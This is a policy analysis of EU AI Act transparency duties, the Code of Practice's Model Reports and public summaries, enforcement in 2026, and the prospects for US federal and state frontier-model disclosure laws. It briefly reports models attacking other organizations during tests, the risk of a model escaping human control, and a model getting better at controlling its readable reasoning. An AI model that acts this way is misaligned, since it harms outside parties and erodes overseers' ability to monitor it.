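Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market. As a rule of thumb, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. The threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53 is a thousand times higher, so Article 53 covers many smaller models that SB 53 doesn't. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and companies that sign the Code of Practice promise two further documents for those models.

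| Document | Who gets it | Which models | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | AI Office, on request | All general-purpose models, except some open-source ones | From the day the model goes on the market; kept up to date |
| Information for firms that build on the model (Article 53, Annex XII) | Business customers | Same | Same |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | Public | All general-purpose models | From the day the model goes on the market |
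| Model Report (Code of Practice) | AI Office | Signatories' systemic-risk models | By the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later |
| Summary of the Model Report (Code of Practice, Measure 10.2) | Public | Same, with exceptions | No date |

The technical documentation describes the model's architecture, how the company trained it, and the data, computing power and energy used. For systemic-risk models, Annex XI also requires test results and descriptions of adversarial testing and of changes to the model such as alignment and fine-tuning. Only the regulator receives this information, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring an account of alignment measures.

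Annex XII covers the information for firms that build the model into their own products, including API customers. They should be told the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its input and output formats, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The Commission's list does not include how often attacks succeed or which of the developer's filters apply to API requests. A customer could still argue that it should receive some of this information, because this part of the Act is meant to help customers understand the model's limitations as well as its capabilities, and a weakness to prompt injection is a serious limitation.

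The Commission says developers must offer this information proactively. OpenAI's customers can use a form to request its EU AI Act documentation. A clinic in Lyon that builds an assistant on OpenAI's API can therefore ask for documents that its patients have no right to see.

Companies must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train a model. The summary helps authors and publishers find out whether a company used their work. Like the summaries required by California's AB 2013, it doesn't have to mention safety tests.

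Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare the documents for the AI Office and for customers if the license is truly free, the weights are public and the model has no systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, because of the model's reach or its possible harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It presumes a model has such capabilities if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Almost any model that needs a transparency report in California therefore counts as a systemic-risk model if the company offers it in the EU, unless the Commission accepts an argument that it shouldn't.

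The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Article 55 could therefore apply to a company that trains a very capable model with too little computing power to be covered by SB 53.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore know about a model long before customers do. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of systemic-risk models in 2025.

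Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including with adversarial testing; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model against theft and attack. It doesn't require the developer to publish anything.

### The Model Report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns Article 55 into ten commitments. In the seventh, a company promises to write a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a systemic-risk model on the market, and to give the AI Office access to the report by the day it does so.

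The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes risks more broadly. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the chapter, Siméon Campos called Model Reports "basically system cards". They have the same purpose, but a Model Report must contain things that system cards often leave out:

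- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail
- the results of every relevant test, how the company ran and scored it, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs
- the risks with the safeguards in place, compared with the risks when testers push the model to its full ability
- every safety measure and its limitations
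- the versions on sale, including differences in their safeguards
- the system prompt, the principles the model should follow and the topics it should refuse
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason there were none
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

Mowshowitz asked what score would have changed Anthropic's verdict on biological weapons. A good answer on the conditions for failure would give the AI Office that information. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only its model's best behavior. The item on versions would be especially useful to API customers because it should show whether the API has weaker safeguards than the chat product, but customers don't get a copy under the Code.

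The Code also covers side effects of alignment training. It mentions, as an example of a limitation to report, that training a model on examples of bad behavior can make the behavior harder to spot later. It suggests telling the AI Office if a model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read. OpenAI's finding that Astra had become better at controlling its working text would be worth reporting for the same reason.

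A company can't redact the report it sends to the AI Office unless national security law requires it to. Small companies can give less detail, and one report can cover several models if their risk assessments can't be understood separately.

The company must update the report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include new tools, more computing per answer, a serious incident, and new methods that show the old tests were misleading. A "pro" setting, whose status in California is unclear, could therefore require an update in the EU. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before offering the changed version. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving the update internally.

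A company must also send an updated report for each of its most capable models at least every six months. No update is due if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. An API customer whose model changes under the same name may never hear about these updates.

### What Measure 10.2 asks companies to publish

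Under Measure 10.2, a company promises to publish a summary of its safety framework and of each Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company may remove material "to not undermine the effectiveness of safety and/or security mitigations" or "to protect sensitive commercial information".

Readers can easily miss the condition. For example, *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the summaries as something signatories "must publish", without mentioning the condition, the permitted removals or the exception for safer models.

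The summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safety and security measures in place. It doesn't have to include test scores, the company's reasons for accepting the risks, the names of outside evaluators or a description of alignment training. Alignment training could appear as one of the safety measures, but one sentence on it would probably be enough.

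The measure doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company will decide first. It could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that a public summary would add nothing to safety. Critics could reply that customers need to know which safeguards the developer has left to them, and that outside researchers can find mistakes a small regulator misses. The chapter's preamble says that companies should interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which supports the critics, but it also says the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk.

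A company would find it hard to defend publishing nothing about a new frontier model. This would be easier to defend for a weaker model, and the company may not have to, because the Code requires no summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" under its criteria when compared with a "safe reference model". The company must justify the comparison in its Model Report, where the AI Office, but not the public, can challenge it.

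OpenAI said it gave GPT-4.1 no system card because the model was no more intelligent than o3. That reasoning would be a natural starting point for such a claim. A public summary would be most useful for this kind of release, since the company might publish nothing else, whereas customers usually get a system card for a flagship model.

Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline for publishing the summary, so a company could publish it three months after launch without missing any date in the Code. The Code sets a deadline for the Model Report. California requires its summaries by deployment.

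### Who signed, and what the others must do

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission had listed 28 in April. It isn't clear why the number fell, though a company can withdraw at any time.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has therefore promised Model Reports and conditional public summaries, but has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

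Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Nvidia, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai aren't on the September list either, but that alone doesn't show that they refused.

A company that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, which should make compliance easier.

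None of this requires a non-signatory to publish a safety summary. Meta could satisfy the AI Office in private and publish only the summary of its training content. Its Muse Spark reports are voluntary under EU law.

Signing seems to have made little difference to how much companies publish. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the public documentation of 39 models. The 18 models from signatories (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) scored 27.6 on average and the others 26.3. Signatories did much better on information about use and deployment (63.0% against 46.8%) but worse on training data (45.1% against 51.2%). The other group probably has more downloadable models, whose developers can hardly avoid documenting the architecture and how to get the files. The comparison also leaves out what signatories send to the AI Office, which is most of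 what they promised.

### Has any company published a summary under the Code?

OpenAI has published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as the public summary of its safety framework that the Code calls for.

Summaries of Model Reports are harder to identify because the Code doesn't require companies to label them. No company is known to have presented a document as the Measure 10.2 summary for a particular model, though one may have done so unnoticed.

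The most likely candidate is the "Model Report" section of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which has a summary for each model. The one for Claude Opus 4.7 summarizes Anthropic's assessments of the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards in a table, which is close to what Measure 10.2 calls for. But the section's name doesn't prove a link to the Code, because Anthropic was already using it for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet documentation before the Commission published the Code in July 2025.

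If the Opus 4.7 page does count, Anthropic already publishes much more than the Code requires. Anthropic describes the page as "accessible highlights" of longer technical assessments. A system card gives the test conditions, the failures and the reasoning behind the conclusions. A customer needs these details to judge whether a result applies to its own product. The page is quicker to read and easier to compare across Claude models.

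A system card could also serve as the summary. The Astra card reports both risk results and safeguards, so it seems to cover everything Measure 10.2 requires. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* presents system cards for major releases as a practice of many years, alongside the company's newer work to meet the Code. But outsiders can't see the Model Report, so they can't tell whether a card summarizes it fairly.

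### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it. Asked about the OpenAI incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

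The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The higher ceiling in *Global AI Governance Overview*, €35 million or 7%, is for practices the Act bans outright. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, 3% is €600 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

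The Code has no penalties of its own. To fine a signatory for failing to publish a summary, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, and Article 55 doesn't mention publication. The missing summary might lead the AI Office to look more closely at the company, but it would be a weak basis for a fine. A missing training summary is a much simpler case, because Article 53 requires companies to publish one.

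The later deadline for older models, 2 August 2027, probably applies to all three of the drafters' examples of systemic-risk models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

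The second set shows that more than 30 companies had no detailed summary a year after the Act's clearest duty to publish began, though some may have had only older models with the 2027 deadline. If so many companies haven't published a document that the law plainly requires, a conditional promise in a voluntary code is unlikely to lead companies to publish a summary for every release.

A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and the AI Office can run its own tests if the answers are insufficient. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were dated 24 August and titled "Simple request for information". Heada that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55. The office has also opened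 channels for complaints, whistleblowing and reports from firms that build on models, so an API customer who never received the Annex XII information can complain to it.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after their models attacked other organizations during tests. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission found the information they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers tests run before a model reaches the market, but a Commission official thought it could apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

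The two companies promised more under the Code than the Act may require. Signatories agree to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. California allows 15 days and sets a much higher threshold for harm. But reports under the Code also go to the authorities, and companies don't have to publish them under the Code.

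Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told reporters that companies shouldn't put systems they consider very dangerous on the market. That is a reasonable position for a regulator, but it gives companies a reason to describe the dangers more mildly in their public documents.

On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine under these rules since then.

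### An API-only release in the EU

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, has signed the Code and sells API access to customers in France. The AI Office gets a full Model Report. The French customers get instructions for integrating Heron and information about its limits. The public gets a summary of the training content and, if Larkfield considers it necessary, a safety summary such as this:

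> Larkfield assessed the risk that Heron could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale, or escape human control. It judged each risk acceptable. Larkfield filters API requests, checks the identity of high-volume customers and stores the model's weights on restricted servers.

The EU summary is shorter than the report Larkfield would publish in California, but it is more useful to a customer in one respect because it mentions the filters, which Heron's California report left out. The summary has to describe the safety measures in place, although Larkfield could cut details that would help an attacker.

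Larkfield wouldn't have to publish a safety summary if Heron qualified as similarly safe to an older model, or if Larkfield hadn't signed the Code. The EU therefore doesn't require a public safety document for each release, whether the model is offered through an API, in a chat product or as a download. A customer in France who wants a public risk summary on launch day can rely more on California law, which requires one from every large developer that deploys a new frontier model.

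## Will the EU or the United States require more between now and 2036?

In the United States and the EU, only California so far requires a public report on each new frontier model. The chance that governments will require more over the next ten years varies by government and by kind of document.

### Four separate questions

A new law could settle one of these questions and leave the others open.

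| Question | What would count as yes | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does any US state require a public report for each release? | A law in force that makes developers publish a safety document on each new frontier model by launch | Yes, in California; New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027 |
| Will federal law require one? | The same duty, from Congress or from an agency with the power to bind companies | No |
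| Will EU law require one? | A public safety document on every new systemic-risk model, even if the developer hasn't signed the Code or considers publication unnecessary | No |
| Will any of these laws cover alignment measures? | A public account of how the developer trained and tested the model to behave as intended, even if its safety framework doesn't rely on this | No |

In each case the duty has to cover API-only releases. A report that goes only to a regulator doesn't count, nor does a voluntary agreement or a law that a court has blocked. A law that lets companies postpone publication for a few secret or restricted releases can still count, as long as an ordinary API launch triggers the report. A law that takes effect before the end of 2036 counts even if it later expires.

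### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. If it passed as written, federal law would newly require a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The bill borrows California's definition of "deploy" almost word for word, so an API launch would trigger the report even if nobody could download the model.

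The contents are close to California's, but several of the rules around them differ:

- **Who reports on risk.** Every frontier developer would have to publish its risk assessments and their results. California asks this only of large ones. However, the clause refers to assessments made under a company's framework, and only large developers need a framework, so a small one could say it has nothing to report.
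- **Who is large.** The bill counts spending as well as sales. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A well-funded laboratory with modest sales would escape California's stricter duties but not these.
- **Modified models.** A substantial modification is a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. A Commerce Department official would write detailed criteria within 180 days. The definition does not clearly cover a company that retrains a model and keeps selling it in the same way under the same name.
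- **Late reports.** The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. A report published thirty days late could cost up to $30 million.
- **Redactions.** The company would have to send the government an unredacted copy.

A developer could postpone the public report on a restricted-access release if its customers had to keep the deployment confidential for security reasons. It would still have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the original deadline, and publish the report once it deployed the model without those conditions. A release like Claude Mythos Preview might qualify if the partners had signed suitable agreements.

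The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only statements that the company knows to be inaccurate, and only in the transparency report, while California's ban extends to blog posts and interviews. The official could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, so if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

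The required contents don't include alignment training. As in California, it would appear only as a step the company took under its own framework. But the official could regulate the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports, which might make it harder to publish something as thin as the invented Larkfield report on Heron. California's officials have no clear power to set such rules.

### Where the bills stand

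The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have required large developers to disclose which risks they had assessed before releasing a new model, what they found and what they did about it. These rules and a freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

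The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. A September copy of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

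H.R. 8094, a House bill, would let a federal commission decide which information companies must publish, and would require the commission to let companies comply through a system card or model card. Depending on who sat on the commission, the resulting report could be more or less demanding than one based on a fixed list. In the Senate, a draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The audits described in the draft look for political bias.

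### What the 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January, they can choose which bills get a hearing and a vote, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree.

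A presidential veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have imposed a similar disclosure rule by requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House may object less to a federal law than to a state one, because it called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its March 2026 legislative framework. A light disclosure rule that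 replaced state laws would fit that description.

Voters have given both parties a reason to act on AI. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a major or even crucial influence on their vote in the congressional races. The poll is limited evidence of support for disclosure, because it asked about AI and data centers together, and many voters may have been thinking of electricity bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says members of both parties support mandatory safety frameworks for frontier developers, but that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

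More than two dozen House members have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with leaders from both parties. Democrats may disagree about who should write the law, since some incoming committee leaders want to protect their committees' authority and are lobbying against a special panel on AI.

### Should a federal law override state laws?

The hardest dispute is over preemption, where a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. States could still enforce their general laws, so California's current lawsuit against OpenAI, which rests on unfair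 competition and public nuisance, could probably have gone ahead under the bill.

Trahan has since changed her mind about preemption. On 19 November she released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stay in force. The new version would also require disclosures about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She hasn't released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

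Whether federal law overrides state rules or sets a minimum that states can add to matters a great deal for alignment. Suppose Congress requires a report with no section on alignment training, and California later requires one. Under the July bill, the federal law would probably override California's requirement. If the federal law only set a minimum, companies would have to publish both the federal report and California's section.

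A federal floor leads to disputes over which law is "more protective", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. For example, a state might require twice as much detail as Congress but give companies a month after launch to publish it. People could reasonably disagree about whether customers were better off, and a court might take years to decide.

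The technology industry argues that complying with fifty different rules, rather than one, wastes money. CCIA, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 passed. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also has little bearing on release disclosures, because the three frontier laws already require nearly the same report and most of the other bills concern different subjects.

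State lawmakers of both parties have resisted preemption. In June, 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. A year earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress will therefore probably find it difficult to override state laws without giving the public something substantial in return.

### Would SB 53 work as the national standard?

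The simplest federal law would copy SB 53. The biggest developers already have to comply with SB 53, so a federal copy would require little more of them, and a federal regulator could then act for customers in every state. The federal law would also stay in place if California repealed its own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which helped shape SB 53, describes working toward harmonized state rules as critical to reducing the burden on developers. Ziosi and colleagues add that Congress can use California's experience as evidence of which parts of the approach work.

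Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as the federal standard, for four reasons. Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. The law sets no minimum standard for those commitments. No agency can update it. And if a company finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 doesn't require it to reduce that risk.

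The objection about updating is stronger against a federal law than against California's. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could amend SB 53 quickly, while Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree it needs changing. If Congress wrote the seven items and four summaries of 2025 into federal law and barred states from adding to them, customers could get only a minimal report until well after 2036.

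The group's criticisms are much less persuasive against a federal law that sets SB 53's requirements as a minimum. Customers in Ohio would gain a federal right to a document that California already requires, and states could still require more. The FRONTIER Act also addresses most of the criticisms. It provides for minimum standards for frameworks, emergency orders against dangerous models, and licensed outside verifiers who would assess the largest developers at least every six months. Companies would also have to publish a redacted report of a separate annual audit. Customers still wouldn't learn how often attacks on an API model succeed, but they could see whether an auditor found that the company had followed its own rules.

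### What the main companies want

In 2025, Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lobbied against SB 53, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional", as quoted in The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025). Anthropic has also proposed its own federal law.

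OpenAI has since become somewhat more open to regulation. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen its rules on monitoring during tests, and neither it nor Anthropic joined the lobbying against Illinois's audits. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside auditing.

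The companies have good commercial reasons for this. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish more than SB 53 requires, so a federal duty would require little new from them and would bind competitors that publish less. But a company can sincerely support a federal report and still oppose a federal minimum that states can add to. Its support for disclosure therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will back the bill Trahan is now writing.

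### What the president can do without Congress

In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding. He also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

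This standard could in theory create a federal duty to publish without a vote in Congress. But the FCC would first need legal authority over companies that train AI models, which an executive order can't provide. A year later, the standard doesn't seem to have progressed. Broadband Breakfast lists that year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement.

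The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on the proposed statement, under which a state law like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even if the commission won that argument, it would remove a state duty without creating a federal one.

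On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't count as the United States requiring more. It could delay a law by giving Congress a reason to wait and see whether the accord works.

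### More state laws

California may require more before the EU or the federal government does. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend tougher rules, including some from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the recommendations he presented on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training and development as well as at deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

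The standards would cover transparency as well as safety and security, so they are the most promising way to improve release documents. A state standard could specify which attacks to test and whether filters must be on or off during testing, so that customers could compare two API models. It could also require a section on alignment training. Newsom doesn't appear to promise either in his proposals, and much of the new information would go to officials. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says the licensed testers would give regulators their unredacted findings.

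Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of this is binding until the legislature passes it, and lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them. During his campaign, Becerra supported funding for one of the other proposals, a public computing service, but that is weak evidence that he would support compulsory standards.

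Other states could follow. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships. Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's failed bill, beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and will enter the Utah Senate in January. A fourth or fifth state law would add little for readers if it required the same report, since companies already publish it online. It would add more if it covered something new, such as the child protection plans in Fiefia's bill.

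### Challenges in court

A court could also strike down disclosure duties, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, governments have more freedom to require factual and uncontroversial information about a product. SB 53's risk summaries fit that description less easily than the plain facts the law also requires.

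An AI company could challenge SB 53's risk summaries by citing two 2024 decisions from the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children.

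California would have a fairly good answer. Those laws concerned harm from what people read and say online, while SB 53 mostly concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The state could also argue that the summaries SB 53 requires report tests the company has already chosen to run. It is hard to predict which side would win. The First Amendment binds Congress too, so a ruling against SB 53's risk summaries would also cast doubt on the same part of the FRONTIER Act.

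A duty to describe alignment training might be easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a duty to judge risk, because "We trained the model on 50,000 examples of refusals" is a fact the company knows. Trade secrets would be the harder objection, but lawmakers could address it by allowing redactions.

Lawsuits can also change a law before a judge rules. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker law that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

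### Routes in the European Union

The quickest change would be to delete the condition from Measure 10.2 of the EU's Code of Practice and add a deadline, so that signatories publish a safety summary for every systemic-risk model by a set date. The AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage updates to the Code when appropriate, but sets no date for them. A revision could help customers a great deal, since most of the leading American developers have signed. But it would not create a binding duty, because Meta and other non-signatories could ignore it and any signatory could withdraw.

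**Implementing and delegated acts.** The European Commission can adopt some detailed rules without a new law. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act let it set common rules for general-purpose models by implementing act if it found the Code inadequate. But such an act can only spell out existing duties, and Article 55 contains no duty to publish. The Commission can also use delegated acts to update the annexes that list the documents developers must provide to the AI Office and to firms that build on their models. It could, for example, require developers to give API customers their prompt-injection results. That might help a customer such as a clinic more than a public summary would, but it wouldn't count as publication.

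An unconditional duty would therefore almost certainly need an amendment to the Act. The 2024 text requires a full evaluation by 2 August 2029 and another every four years, so the second would be due in 2033. The Commission can propose amendments with each one. The original Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, an amendment proposed in August 2029 would enter into force in late 2032, and one proposed in August 2033 would do so in late 2036, just before the deadline used here. Companies would probably also get time to prepare, so a duty proposed in 2033 might not apply until after that deadline.

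The EU can move faster when governments want it to. The Digital Omnibus, a set of changes meant to simplify the AI Act, was proposed in November 2025 and became law in July 2026. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the duties on general-purpose models in force, but the EU will be reluctant to require a new report so soon after easing the burden on companies.

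European lawmakers may also see little to gain from their own version of California's law, because European customers can already read the reports that American companies publish under it. That reason wouldn't apply to a systemic-risk model below California's computing threshold, or to a developer that doesn't sell in California.

### How small yearly chances add up

A law that is unlikely to pass in any one year can still have a substantial chance of passing within ten. If the chance is 5% each year, the chance that it hasn't passed is 95% after one year, 95% of 95% after two, and about 60% after ten, so the chance that it passes within ten years is about 40%.

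| Chance each year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |

This calculation is only an illustration, and the yearly chance won't stay the same. It could rise after Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the chance of a federal law were 5% in each of the next two years and 12% in each of the eight after that, the chance over the whole decade would be about 68%. But six straight years of failed attempts in Congress would be a sign of deep opposition, and the estimate for the remaining years should then be lower.

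Lawmakers' and lawyers' predictions so far are too vague to put into such a table. Obernolte, the bill's main sponsor, was stating an intention when he said he hoped for a vote in December, and Crowell & Moring calls the timing uncertain without giving odds.

### Which outcomes look likely

At least one state will probably still require developers to publish their safety measures in 2036, unless a federal requirement replaces the state laws. Three states have passed nearly the same law, and the biggest developers have adapted to it. The main threat to these laws is a court ruling against compulsory risk summaries.

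There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that the United States will adopt a federal duty to publish these measures by 2036. A bipartisan bill already contains one, the leading companies could comply at little cost, and the attacks of 2026 have made the subject hard for Congress to avoid. The chances are lower in the next two years than in the eight after them, because Democrats want to protect stricter state laws, the White House wants a light national rule, and either side can block the other.

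The chance should rise considerably if Obernolte accepts Trahan's floor or Trump offers to sign a version of the bill. Another serious incident would also raise it, especially one that injures people. A veto threat would lower it for the rest of Trump's term, and a Supreme Court ruling against disclosure laws would lower it for much longer.

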